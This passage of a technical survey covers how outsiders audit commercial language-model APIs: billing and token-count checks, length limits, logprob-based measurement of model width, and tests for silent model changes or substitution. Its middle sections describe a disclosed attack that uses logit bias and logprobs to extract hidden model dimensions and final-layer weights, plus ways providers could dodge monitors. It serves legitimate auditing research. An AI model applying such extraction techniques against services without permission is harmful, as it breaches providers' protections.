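The researchers then tested 15 services that sell access to GPT models and flagged seven. They had no ground truth for these services and did not accuse any of them of deliberate inflation. The flags should also be treated cautiously because six of the seven services scored three points, the minimum for being flagged, and the other scored four.

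Differences between the models may also explain part of the result. All four services offering gpt-4o-mini scored zero, while four of the five offering gpt-5.4-mini were flagged. A model that sets out its steps without being asked could get a high score even on an honest service. The method also depends on customers being able to see every token they pay for, which may not be possible with newer reasoning models. Testing the same models through OpenAI's own service would help separate these explanations from inflation.

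### Overcharging at gateways

Chen and colleagues also mention billing deviations of up to 62.8% at commercial gateways, companies that resell many developers' models through one account. The figure comes from Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, and it measures prices, not false token counts. They ran the same 25-turn conversation five times for each model at ten gateways. They then calculated what each gateway should have charged according to its own published prices and its own reported counts:

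$$C = (n_{\text{in}} - n_{\text{cached}})\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{cached}}\,p_{\text{cached}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}$$

The expected charge depends on the number of tokens and the price per token. For gpt-4o, eight gateways charged exactly the expected amount, one charged 7.6% too much, and another charged 62.8% too much (11.09 instead of 6.81). Overcharges on other models included 9.9%, 15.0% and 15.5%.

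The formula uses the reported counts, so it can't detect a false count or an unnecessarily long answer. One gateway with no price discrepancy on gpt-4o reported 365,097 output tokens for the test conversation, 82% more than the 201,060 on OpenAI's own service. The gateway may have served a different model or added its own instructions, but auditors can't tell from the bill whether it did either.

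A missing cache discount doesn't appear as an overcharge either. OpenAI charged less for almost half of the conversation's input because it treated that part as cached. Lin and colleagues set cached tokens to zero for gateways that gave no such discount, and seven of the ten gateways have a zero for gpt-4o. Customers of those gateways could pay more than at OpenAI even though the bill matched the price list.

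### Answers cut off at the maximum

The stop reason normally shows when a response has reached the maximum output length. But automatically marked tests usually count a cut-off answer as wrong, even if the model was about to solve the problem, so the score partly measures the token budget.

In a usage record printed by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini used 2,624 reasoning tokens and 326 answer tokens on a short problem about a ship's speed. Because reasoning tokens count toward the length limit, a limit of 2,000 tokens would have left the customer with no visible answer. A limit of 2,800 would have cut the answer off after 176 tokens, before it reached the result at the end.

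The same limit also affects some subjects much more than others. For one experiment, Wang and colleagues sorted reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs into five groups of roughly equal size, from shortest to longest:

| Subject | Shortest fifth | Longest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | Up to 500 tokens | Over 1,100 tokens |
| Medicine | Up to 500 tokens | Over 1,200 tokens |
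| Programming | Up to 2,000 tokens | Over 8,000 tokens |
| Mathematics | Up to 2,000 tokens | Over 10,000 tokens |

A limit of 6,000 tokens would have cut off about two fifths of the reasoning in mathematics and programming, but less than a fifth in the other two subjects. These figures only measure length, so they don't show how many correct answers would have been lost. But if harder problems take longer to solve, a low limit cuts off the hardest ones first. In a test for dangerous capabilities, that would make a model look safer than it is.

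Evaluators can check whether a length limit affected their results by reporting how many answers reached it and repeating the analysis without them. Chen and colleagues did so in their study of lengthened answers, where the limit was 4,096 tokens. Of 10,000 answers, 131 (1.31%) reached it, and leaving those out didn't change the conclusion.

Gateways can add hidden limits, and may drop early parts of a conversation or the end of an answer without telling the customer. To test for this, Lin and colleagues told the model that it was a toy expert with a favourite toy, changed the toy partway through the 25-turn conversation, and asked about both toys at the end. With gpt-4o, OpenAI's own service passed both final checks in all five runs. One gateway passed one check in one run and the other in two. It may have dropped the earlier turns, but a weaker model could also have failed the checks with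 the full conversation.

### A minimum of 16 tokens

Some audits need only very short outputs, and a provider can obstruct them by refusing such requests. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began rejecting output limits below 16 tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues noticed this because they detect model changes by requesting a single token and its logprobs (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). OpenAI's own API still accepted these requests.

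The rule prevents the customer from setting the maximum below 16 tokens, but the model can still stop earlier by itself. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that one request an hour costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. If every response ran to 16 tokens, the cost at the same prices would be twelve times as high, at about $1.70 a year for each monitored service, which is still affordable.

Such a rule would be a bigger obstacle to audits that depend on a very low maximum. Rando and Tramèr, for example, used limits of one and two tokens to confirm that Claude 3's stream chunks were tokens.

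OpenAI's motive is unknown, and the change may have been a side effect of a technical update. The setting is named "max_output_tokens" in the error message but "max_tokens" in OpenRouter's general documentation, which gives 1 as the lowest value. The different name could mean that requests had begun to reach OpenAI through another interface, but this is only a guess. An auditor who relied on OpenRouter's documentation would not have known about the minimum until a request failed.

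### Context limits and model design

Providers also advertise a context limit, the maximum number of tokens that the prompt and the output can occupy together. Hidden reasoning takes up part of this space, so customers can't use all of it for their own text.

If a service accepts a prompt of the advertised length, its model and hardware can process that many tokens at least some of the time. Auditors can't infer much about how the service does this, because the developer may have chosen an attention design that needs less memory, stored numbers less precisely or used more hardware. Two models with the same limit can therefore have quite different designs, and the limit doesn't reveal a model's width, depth or parameter count.

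A low limit is even harder to interpret, because it may be a business decision. Lin and colleagues point out that a gateway's limit can be lower than that of the model behind it, and a developer could also restrict long requests to save money. Higher prices for long inputs may be a better clue to the provider's costs.

A model can also accept a long text without using all of it well. On OpenAI's own service, where no gateway could have removed earlier turns, gpt-4o-mini passed one of the two final memory checks in one of five runs and the other in two. The older gpt-3.5-turbo failed both checks every time.

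## What logprobs reveal about a model's design

Unlike token counts and length limits, logprobs can reveal a model's width. The model computes its scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers, and the width is the length of that list. In 2024, two research groups used this to measure the width of closed OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features involved, and by late 2026 several leading models returned no logprobs.

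### The softmax bottleneck

After processing a prompt, a model has a list $h$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width. It multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights, $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the list of logits:

$$z = Wh$$

A model's vocabulary is much larger than its width. Meta's first Llama models, for example, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths of 4,096 to 8,192. The smallest computes 32,000 logits from 4,096 numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck, after the formula that turns logits into probabilities.

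Suppose a model has a width of only two and a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Token | Row of W | Logit after prompt A, h = (1, 0) | Logit after prompt B, h = (1, 1) | Logit after prompt C, h = (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| clear | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| grey | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| falling | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Each logit is the sum of two products, so "blue" gets 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 after prompt C. Outputs A and B are independent, because neither is a multiple of the other. Output C is not independent of them, because it equals twice output A plus output B for every token. Any further output would also be a combination of A and B, because $h$ has only two numbers to vary. Someone who saw only the outputs could therefore work out the width.

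The same counting works on full-size models. If a model has a width of 4,096, each of the first 4,096 outputs normally adds a new direction, and every later output is a combination of earlier ones. The count gives a minimum for the width, because a model may not use all of it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) counted about 757 directions in GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, and found that the model uses only that many (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*).

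Rounding complicates the count because it keeps later outputs from being exact combinations of earlier ones. Researchers therefore calculate the strength of each direction and look for a sharp drop, beyond which only rounding errors remain. On open models, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 4,096 for Llama 7B and 8,192 for Llama 65B, which match the models' actual widths. For a Pythia model, they found it at 2,047, one less than its actual width.

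Services return logprobs, which differ from the logits by a constant that changes with each prompt. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) show in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that subtracting the average from each list of logprobs removes this constant, and that the outputs still have at most $d$ independent directions, where $d$ is the model's hidden size.

### OpenAI's models in early 2024

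A bigger obstacle was that no commercial service known to the researchers returned a score for every token. OpenAI returned logprobs for only the top five tokens. It also offered logit bias, a setting that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to keep a word out of the answers. Customers could use this setting to lift an unlikely token into the top five, then use the returned logprobs to learn scores that OpenAI did not mean to show.

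Nine of the paper's fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. After getting OpenAI's permission, they measured five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
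| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths, so this is one of the few inferences about closed models that researchers have checked against ground truth. The results also show that a model's name can be a poor guide to its design, since babbage-002 is a quarter narrower than babbage.

The researchers also recovered the final layer, $W$, of ada and babbage, but not its exact weights, because different weights can produce the same logits. Doubling every number in $W$ and halving every number in $h$, for example, leaves the logits the same, as do many more complicated changes. After allowing for these changes, the recovered layers were nearly identical to OpenAI's.

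The final layer is a small part of a model. In Llama 7B, it has about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers. The counting argument depends on the final step being a plain multiplication, which the earlier steps are not.

The researchers published the widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002 because OpenAI had already retired those models. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. To protect the weights, they did not extract the final layers of the three newer models, and they deleted the data from the attack.

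Finlayson and colleagues, working independently, did publish an estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs in February 2024 and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They inferred a width of 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the count. About 500 faulty outputs would explain the difference. They put the cost of such a measurement at under $1,000.

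This step is much less certain than the measurement. Developers often choose other round numbers. The width of babbage-002, 1,536, is three times 512, and two of the first Llama models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. The measured range includes 4,608, which is nine times 512. The figures that OpenAI confirmed privately can't settle the question, because they are unpublished and are for different versions of the model.

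### The output space as a signature

The bottleneck also limits which outputs a model can produce. The model in the example can produce the logits 7, 4, 2 and −3, but no prompt could make it produce 7, 4, 2 and 0. Finlayson and colleagues call the set of possible outputs the model's image and propose using it as a signature. Two models with the same width would almost never have the same image, because training gives each a different $W$.

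One test used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also released copies saved during training. An output from one copy of the smallest model fitted that copy's image (the space containing all its possible outputs), but not the images of the copies saved just before and after it, or of similar models. An auditor with a complete output could therefore identify which of several known models had produced it, even without knowing the prompt.

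Comparing the outputs and the image at two dates could also help explain an update:

| What changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither the logits nor the image | No update |
| The logits only | New hidden instructions, or further training that left the final layer alone |
| The image, in a limited number of directions | A LoRA update, which adapts a model by adding a small correction to its weights |
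| The image as a whole | Further training of the whole model |

These explanations follow from the mathematics, but the researchers did not test them on a commercial service. For the LoRA case, they left finding an efficient way to make the comparison to future work.

Auditors could also use the signature to catch companies that sell an open model in breach of its licence. A match would be strong evidence, because unrelated models are very unlikely to share a signature. A mismatch would not clear the company, since a little further training can change the signature.

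The image can also reveal tokens that a model never ranks first. In the example, the logit for "clear" always equals 60% of the logit for "blue" plus 20% of the logit for "grey" and 20% of the logit for "falling". A weighted average can't exceed the largest of its parts, so whatever the prompt, another token scores higher than "clear" unless all four tie. At temperature zero, the model would never write "clear". Evaluators could use such tokens to find requests that a model can't carry out, such as repeating a particular string.

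A provider that wants to mislead auditors can disguise a model's width. Carlini and colleagues added extra directions filled with random noise to GPT-2 Small, which made it look 1,024 wide instead of 768. The noise was too small to materially affect the model's predictions.

### How the providers responded

According to the companion page for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers discovered the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial services. They notified the affected companies that December and waited the customary 90 days. Google then changed its service, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

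Both companies limited the use of logit bias together with logprobs. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a customer noticed that the list of top logprobs now went up to 20 tokens instead of five. The customer also noticed that logit bias no longer removed tokens from the list, so customers could no longer control which logprobs they saw. Anthropic didn't need such a limit because it had never offered logit bias.

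The restriction makes the measurement more expensive but not impossible. According to Carlini and colleagues, the measurement costs about ten times less with both logprobs and logit bias than with logit bias alone. Removing logit bias would stop their method, but customers use it to block unwanted words and to control the form of an answer. Developers could also build models without the bottleneck, but they would have to train them from scratch.

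### Number formats

Even a short list of logprobs can show which number format a service uses to compute its logits. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP32 in 32, so BF16 values are further apart. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring values are 0.125 apart in BF16 and about 0.000002 apart in FP32. Logprobs preserve the differences between logits, so this spacing is still detectable in them.

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) shows that 20 logprobs from a single response can reliably distinguish four number formats. The paper reports that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. This helps an auditor check whether two services run a model in the same way. But a service can store its weights in one format and compute the logits in another, so the result does not establish the precision of the whole model.

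### NightVision: one logprob per token

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) showed that an outsider can estimate a model's width without logit bias or a list of alternative tokens. The paper's method, NightVision, estimates width using only the logprob of each token the model writes. It also uses response times to estimate the model's depth and parameter count.

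The width estimate relies on the same bottleneck, but its data are much harder to collect. To compare outputs, the researchers need logprobs for the same tokens after many different prompts. Since they can't choose which logprobs the service returns, they have to sample until enough of the same tokens appear by chance.

In tests on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters and widths of up to 4,096, NightVision's width estimate was off by 23% on average. It was exact for four models when rounded to a multiple of 128, and within 10% for twelve. With a 23% error, a width of 4,096 would come out as roughly 3,150 or 5,040, which is too imprecise to tell many common designs apart.

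The worst errors were between 49% and 64%. One likely reason is too little data for those models, which causes the method to find only some of the directions and underestimate the width. This happened with Llama 3.1 8B even at the largest budget. Wider models need more data, so the problem would probably be worse for a model wider than any in the test.

For the depth, NightVision measures how long the model takes to start answering prompts of different lengths. When a prompt is very long, most of that time goes into attention, in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. The work grows with the square of the prompt length, and every layer repeats it:

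$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

Here $T$ is the response time, $L$ the number of layers, $\ell$ the prompt length in tokens and $d$ the width. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the hardware and software, and the researchers estimated them from open models with known designs.

The timings can be used to estimate only the product of depth and width, so an error in the width estimate causes an opposite error in the depth estimate. Suppose a model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, but the width estimate is 25% too low, at 3,072. The depth estimate would then be about 43 layers. Because the parameter count is roughly proportional to $L \times d^2$, the estimated count would also be about 25% too low.

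With the width already known, the average error for models with at least 3 billion parameters was about 53% for both depth and parameter count. When Ellis and colleagues ran the whole method on a set of larger models, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. The best individual results were much closer, such as those for Qwen2.5-7B, where the depth was off by 16% and the parameter count by 14% with the width known. For models below 3 billion parameters, the errors were often over 100%, probably because attention no longer dominated the response time.

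Another weakness is that the constants are not the same for every model. Most of the models fitted the same line, but the Qwen3.5 family needed a different one, and an outsider might not know which line to use for a closed model. The researchers also ran the models themselves, while a commercial service has its own hardware, queues and traffic from other customers. They did not test the timing method in varied serving environments or show that any part of NightVision works on a closed commercial model.

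Cost would be a serious obstacle. NightVision needed between $10^{11}$ and $10^{12}$ tokens per model, with a median of about $4 \times 10^{11}$. At $3 per million tokens, the input price that Chauvin and colleagues use for GPT-4.1, the median would cost $1.2 million. Most of the tokens are in about ten billion very short requests. Even at 20,000 requests a minute, these would take almost a year, during which the provider might replace the model. NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the method from 2024.

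### Which services return logprobs now

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues checked the 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, each of which is one model offered by one provider. Of the 710 that answered a test request, 164 (23%) returned logprobs when asked. These included all available xAI models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. xAI returned eight logprobs per token, Azure and Fireworks five, and the other providers 20. Anyone can look up an open-weight model's width, so for these models logprobs are more useful for checking which model a provider is really running.

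Logprobs have become less common among newer closed models. OpenAI's reasoning models haven't offered them since o1-preview, according to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. Some later models can answer with reasoning switched off, but support for logprobs in this mode has been uneven. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum discussion from spring 2026, a customer tested four models this way. All four returned the logprob of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned five alternatives, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 produced a server error when asked for two or more. Another customer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still not from its smaller version. The customers couldn't tell whether the missing alternatives were due to a policy or a fault.

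In the GPT-6 family, OpenAI still offers logprobs on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when customers switch reasoning off, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

Google has also reduced access to logprobs. A customer reported in *Get logprobs at output token level* that they had reached a daily limit after three requests with logprobs. In spring 2026, customers wrote in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that logprobs had stopped working overnight on preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1. That summer, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the service was working as intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

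Anthropic's own API does not return logprobs. Anthropic also offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's models, but according to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, that interface ignores the logprobs and logit bias settings. A customer who switches from OpenAI to Claude through this interface therefore gets an answer with no logprobs and no error message.

NightVision's width estimate can't be used on many of the models that outsiders would most like to measure. It needs at least one logprob per token, which Ellis and colleagues describe as the minimum that modern services provide, but Claude, Gemini 3 and GPT-6 Astra don't provide any. It also needs an adjustable temperature, which these Claude and GPT-6 models don't allow either.

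### From width to total size

An accurate measurement of a model's width can show that a service is not running the advertised model. If a developer has published a width of 8,192 and an auditor reliably measures 4,096, the service must be running something else. A change in width is also better evidence of a new model than a change in answers, because ordinary further training doesn't change the width.

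The width says much less about the total number of parameters. In a standard design, the number of parameters in each layer grows with the square of the width, and the total also depends on the number of layers. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, the formula that Ellis and colleagues use comes to approximately:

$$P \approx 2Vd + 13Ld^2$$

Here $P$ is the parameter count and $V$ the vocabulary size. The first term covers the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, and the second covers the layers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, all of these designs are possible:

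| Design | Layers | Total parameters | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16 | 4.5 billion | 4.5 billion |
| Standard | 32 | 8.0 billion | 8.0 billion |
| Standard | 64 | 15.0 billion | 15.0 billion |
| Mixture of experts, using one of eight | 32 | 47.5 billion | 8.0 billion |

Developers avoid very narrow or very wide models because these often perform worse. Finlayson and colleagues note that most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, and so suggest a similar number for GPT-3.5-turbo, counting only active parameters, the ones the model uses for each token.

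In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters but leaves the width unchanged. The mixture-of-experts model in the last row of the table has almost six times as many parameters as the standard model with 32 layers, yet an auditor would measure a width of 4,096 for both. NightVision estimated the width of mixture-of-experts models more accurately than average, with an error of 9%, but the width doesn't indicate how many experts a model has.

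Auditors can estimate a model's total parameter count by testing how much it has memorised, because storing more facts takes more parameters. Ellis and colleagues cite Li (2026), who asks models obscure factual questions and compares their scores with those of open models of known size. This method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on services that return no logprobs.

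## Detecting silent changes and substituted models

A customer who has tested a model usually cares more about whether the same model will answer tomorrow than about its width. Providers change their services to save money, fix faults or respond to misuse, often without announcing it, and some changes are accidental. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. That year, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X also ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions.

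### Change and identity

An outsider can ask whether a service has changed since the last check, or whether it runs the model it claims to run. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat both as the same statistical problem. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a reference gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the service under test. The auditor collects answers from both and tests whether

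$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all prompts } x \text{ and answers } y$$

A change test compares a service with itself at an earlier date, while an identity test compares it with the model the provider names. A service can therefore pass one and fail the other. A reseller that has served a cheap substitute since its first day will pass every change test, but a provider that repairs a faulty server will fail one even though it now serves the right model.

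According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a provider may substitute a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantized version, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory.

It is harder to verify which model is being served when the model is closed. An auditor can generate reference answers for a Llama model from its published weights, but reference answers for a closed model have to come from the developer's own endpoint. The auditor can use them to check whether a reseller matches the developer, but not whether the developer serves the model it names. If the developer quietly switched to a smaller model, new reference answers would come from that model too, and an honest reseller would still match them. For the developer's own service, an outsider can mostly test only for changes after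 the first measurement.

### Why identical requests give different logprobs

Logprobs for the same request vary even when nothing has changed, so the simplest check, sending the same request every day and seeing whether the logprobs stay the same, doesn't work. The variation comes from rounding, not from the random choice of the next token, which the service makes after computing the logprobs.

A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose it keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is rounded away and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A model performs billions of such operations for every token.

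Services process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. A customer's logprobs therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. Successive requests may also go to different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues kept sending GPT-4.1 the same request for two weeks in August 2025, the logprob of each token fluctuated around a stable average. So an auditor has to compare averages and decide whether the difference is larger than the usual fluctuation.

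### Logprob tracking

In their 2025 method, logprob tracking, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send one short prompt and record the logprobs of the first output token. They average each token's logprob over an earlier and a later sample. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between those means:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens in the lists, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average logprobs of token $i$ in the two samples. If a token is missing from one list, the researchers give it the lowest logprob in that list, because its true value can't be higher.

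As an example with invented values, suppose a service returns logprobs for two tokens, "Sure" and "Yes", and the auditor has four responses from each date:

| Response | "Sure", earlier | "Sure", later | "Yes", earlier | "Yes", later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −1.05 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −0.62 | −1.18 | −1.03 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −0.58 | −1.22 | −1.07 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −1.05 |
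| Average | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −1.05 |

The averages differ by 0.10 for "Sure" and 0.15 for "Yes", so $S$ is 0.125. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor pools all eight responses and divides them into two new groups of four. If the service hasn't changed, the dates are irrelevant, and a random division should often give an $S$ just as large. Swapping response 1 between the two dates, for example, gives only 0.0625. Of the 70 possible divisions, only the original and the same division with its two groups swapped reach 0.125. The probability of such a result by chance is 2/70, about 3%, below the usual threshold of 5%.

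### The benchmark

To measure how small a change the method can detect, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. They fine-tuned the models on one to 512 examples, removed some of the weights, or added random noise. They compared logprob tracking with two methods that use only text. One asks 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compares the scores, and the other is Gao and colleagues' model equality testing.

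| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. Logprob tracking has only a slightly higher AUC than the algebra questions, and their intervals overlap, but it costs less than a thousandth as much.

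It also detects much smaller changes. It was reliable when the researchers removed one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions became reliable only when they removed one in 16, and model equality testing only when they removed half. All three methods had more trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning because it changes the weights so little. In one model, a step of ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights about 3,000 times as much as a LoRA step.

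### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They needed a much stricter threshold than in the benchmark, because 8,760 hourly tests a year at the 5% level would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The change in the worked example would have been far too small to meet this threshold.

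They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. The exceptions included xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, where the average rate would have produced about six. This is some evidence that OpenAI kept those models stable, but smaller changes could have gone unnoticed.

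No provider confirmed what had happened. The researchers asked four of them about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without ground truth, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real changes to a model or how many real changes the study missed.

Providers could also avoid detection by recognising the monitoring requests and answering them with the old model. Or they could refuse to return very short outputs, as OpenAI did for some requests through OpenRouter. If a provider makes answers longer by suppressing the end marker, the first token might stay the same, so a test of the first token would miss the change.

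### Change detection without logprobs

Many services return no logprobs, but a customer can still learn something about the model's token scores from which tokens it chooses. B3IT, a method Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues published in February 2026, uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied for first place. At a very low temperature, even a tiny shift in the scores breaks the tie.

The softmax formula shows why. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is

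$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/T}$$

If two candidate tokens have equal logits, each appears half the time at any temperature. If an update raises one logit by 0.01, the split at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.25% to 49.75%, and an auditor would need well over 100,000 answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to one, so the other token almost never appears.

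Exact ties between logits are common, even though logits can take so many different values that ties should almost never occur. The researchers attribute the ties to limited numerical precision and the fluctuations described above. They searched 131 inexpensive endpoints and found suitable prompts on 73–78% of them.

On an extended version of the benchmark, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only text reached 0.61 for the same money. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. This is close to the performance of logprob tracking, though B3IT costs about 16 times as much.

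The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study, but the two studies used different endpoints and thresholds.

One of the eight changes is documented. On 29 January, according to its changelog, the provider Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Two other changes, both to a DeepSeek model, may reflect a similar replacement. The documentation verifies only part of the results, but it shows that the method can detect a real substitution on a commercial service.

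### Comparing whole answers

In model equality testing, the auditor sends the same prompts to the service and the reference several times and compares the answers position by position. If both run the same model, an answer from one should resemble an answer from the other as closely as two answers from the same source resemble each other. The test statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$\text{MMD} = \overline{k}_{PP} + \overline{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\overline{k}_{PQ}$$

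where each $\overline{k}$ is the average number of matching tokens. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 12, and one of each matches at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For identical models it would be close to zero.

Gao and colleagues detected a median of 77.4% of changes such as quantization and watermarking, using ten answers to each of 25 prompts. They detected complete model swaps every time, except between some Llama models, where they caught about three quarters. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial Llama endpoints, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Some of those 11 differed more than an entirely different model would have.

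How well auditors can detect a quantized model depends heavily on the method. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a quantized model's text from the original's, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. When asked what they were, models gave their family and developer, but their statements about size or quantization were correct less than 5% of the time.

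In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues compare one answer from the service with 100 answers from a local copy of the model. They score each answer by how unlikely its words are for the local model and find where the service's answer ranks among the others. Each rank is equally likely if the models are the same, so if the ranks cluster over many prompts, the models differ.

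The researchers varied the share of answers that came from a substitute and averaged the detection rate over all shares. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions. It was 0.049 for both the 8-bit version of a Gemma model and that of a Mistral model. The test flags about 5% of honest services, so it did not detect the 8-bit substitutions. Model equality testing did little better, averaging 0.043 and 0.090.

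Harmless formatting differences can cause false alarms. On one service, model equality testing flagged a Mistral model every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

### Honest services also differ

Providers can run the claimed model at different temperatures, with their own system prompts, or with penalties that discourage repetition. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these choices from substitution. A higher temperature makes all of a model's answers slightly more surprising, whereas occasional substitution makes a few answers very surprising. They run the claimed model locally, find the temperature that best fits all the answers, and count those that are still very surprising. They compare this count with counts from the claimed model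 in a range of configurations.

On 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the detection rate with 200 requests was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. In the main settings with short answers, the rank-based test and model equality testing detected nothing after the researchers calibrated them to tolerate the same honest configurations.

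*API-TAIL* also rarely detected substitution by the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform with its default settings. The detection rate was at most 7%, even when a quarter of the answers came from the substitute. The method also depends on which configurations the auditor lists as honest. When the list left out repetition penalties, the method flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits.

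Neither this method nor the rank-based test can be used on a closed model, because both need its weights.

### Checking resellers against the developer

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, May 2026) introduced an identity test that needs only the developer's endpoint and the reseller's. It uses obscure factual questions that the reference model answers the same way each time, even if the answers are wrong. A repeatable mistake may be more useful than a correct answer, because other models are less likely to share it.

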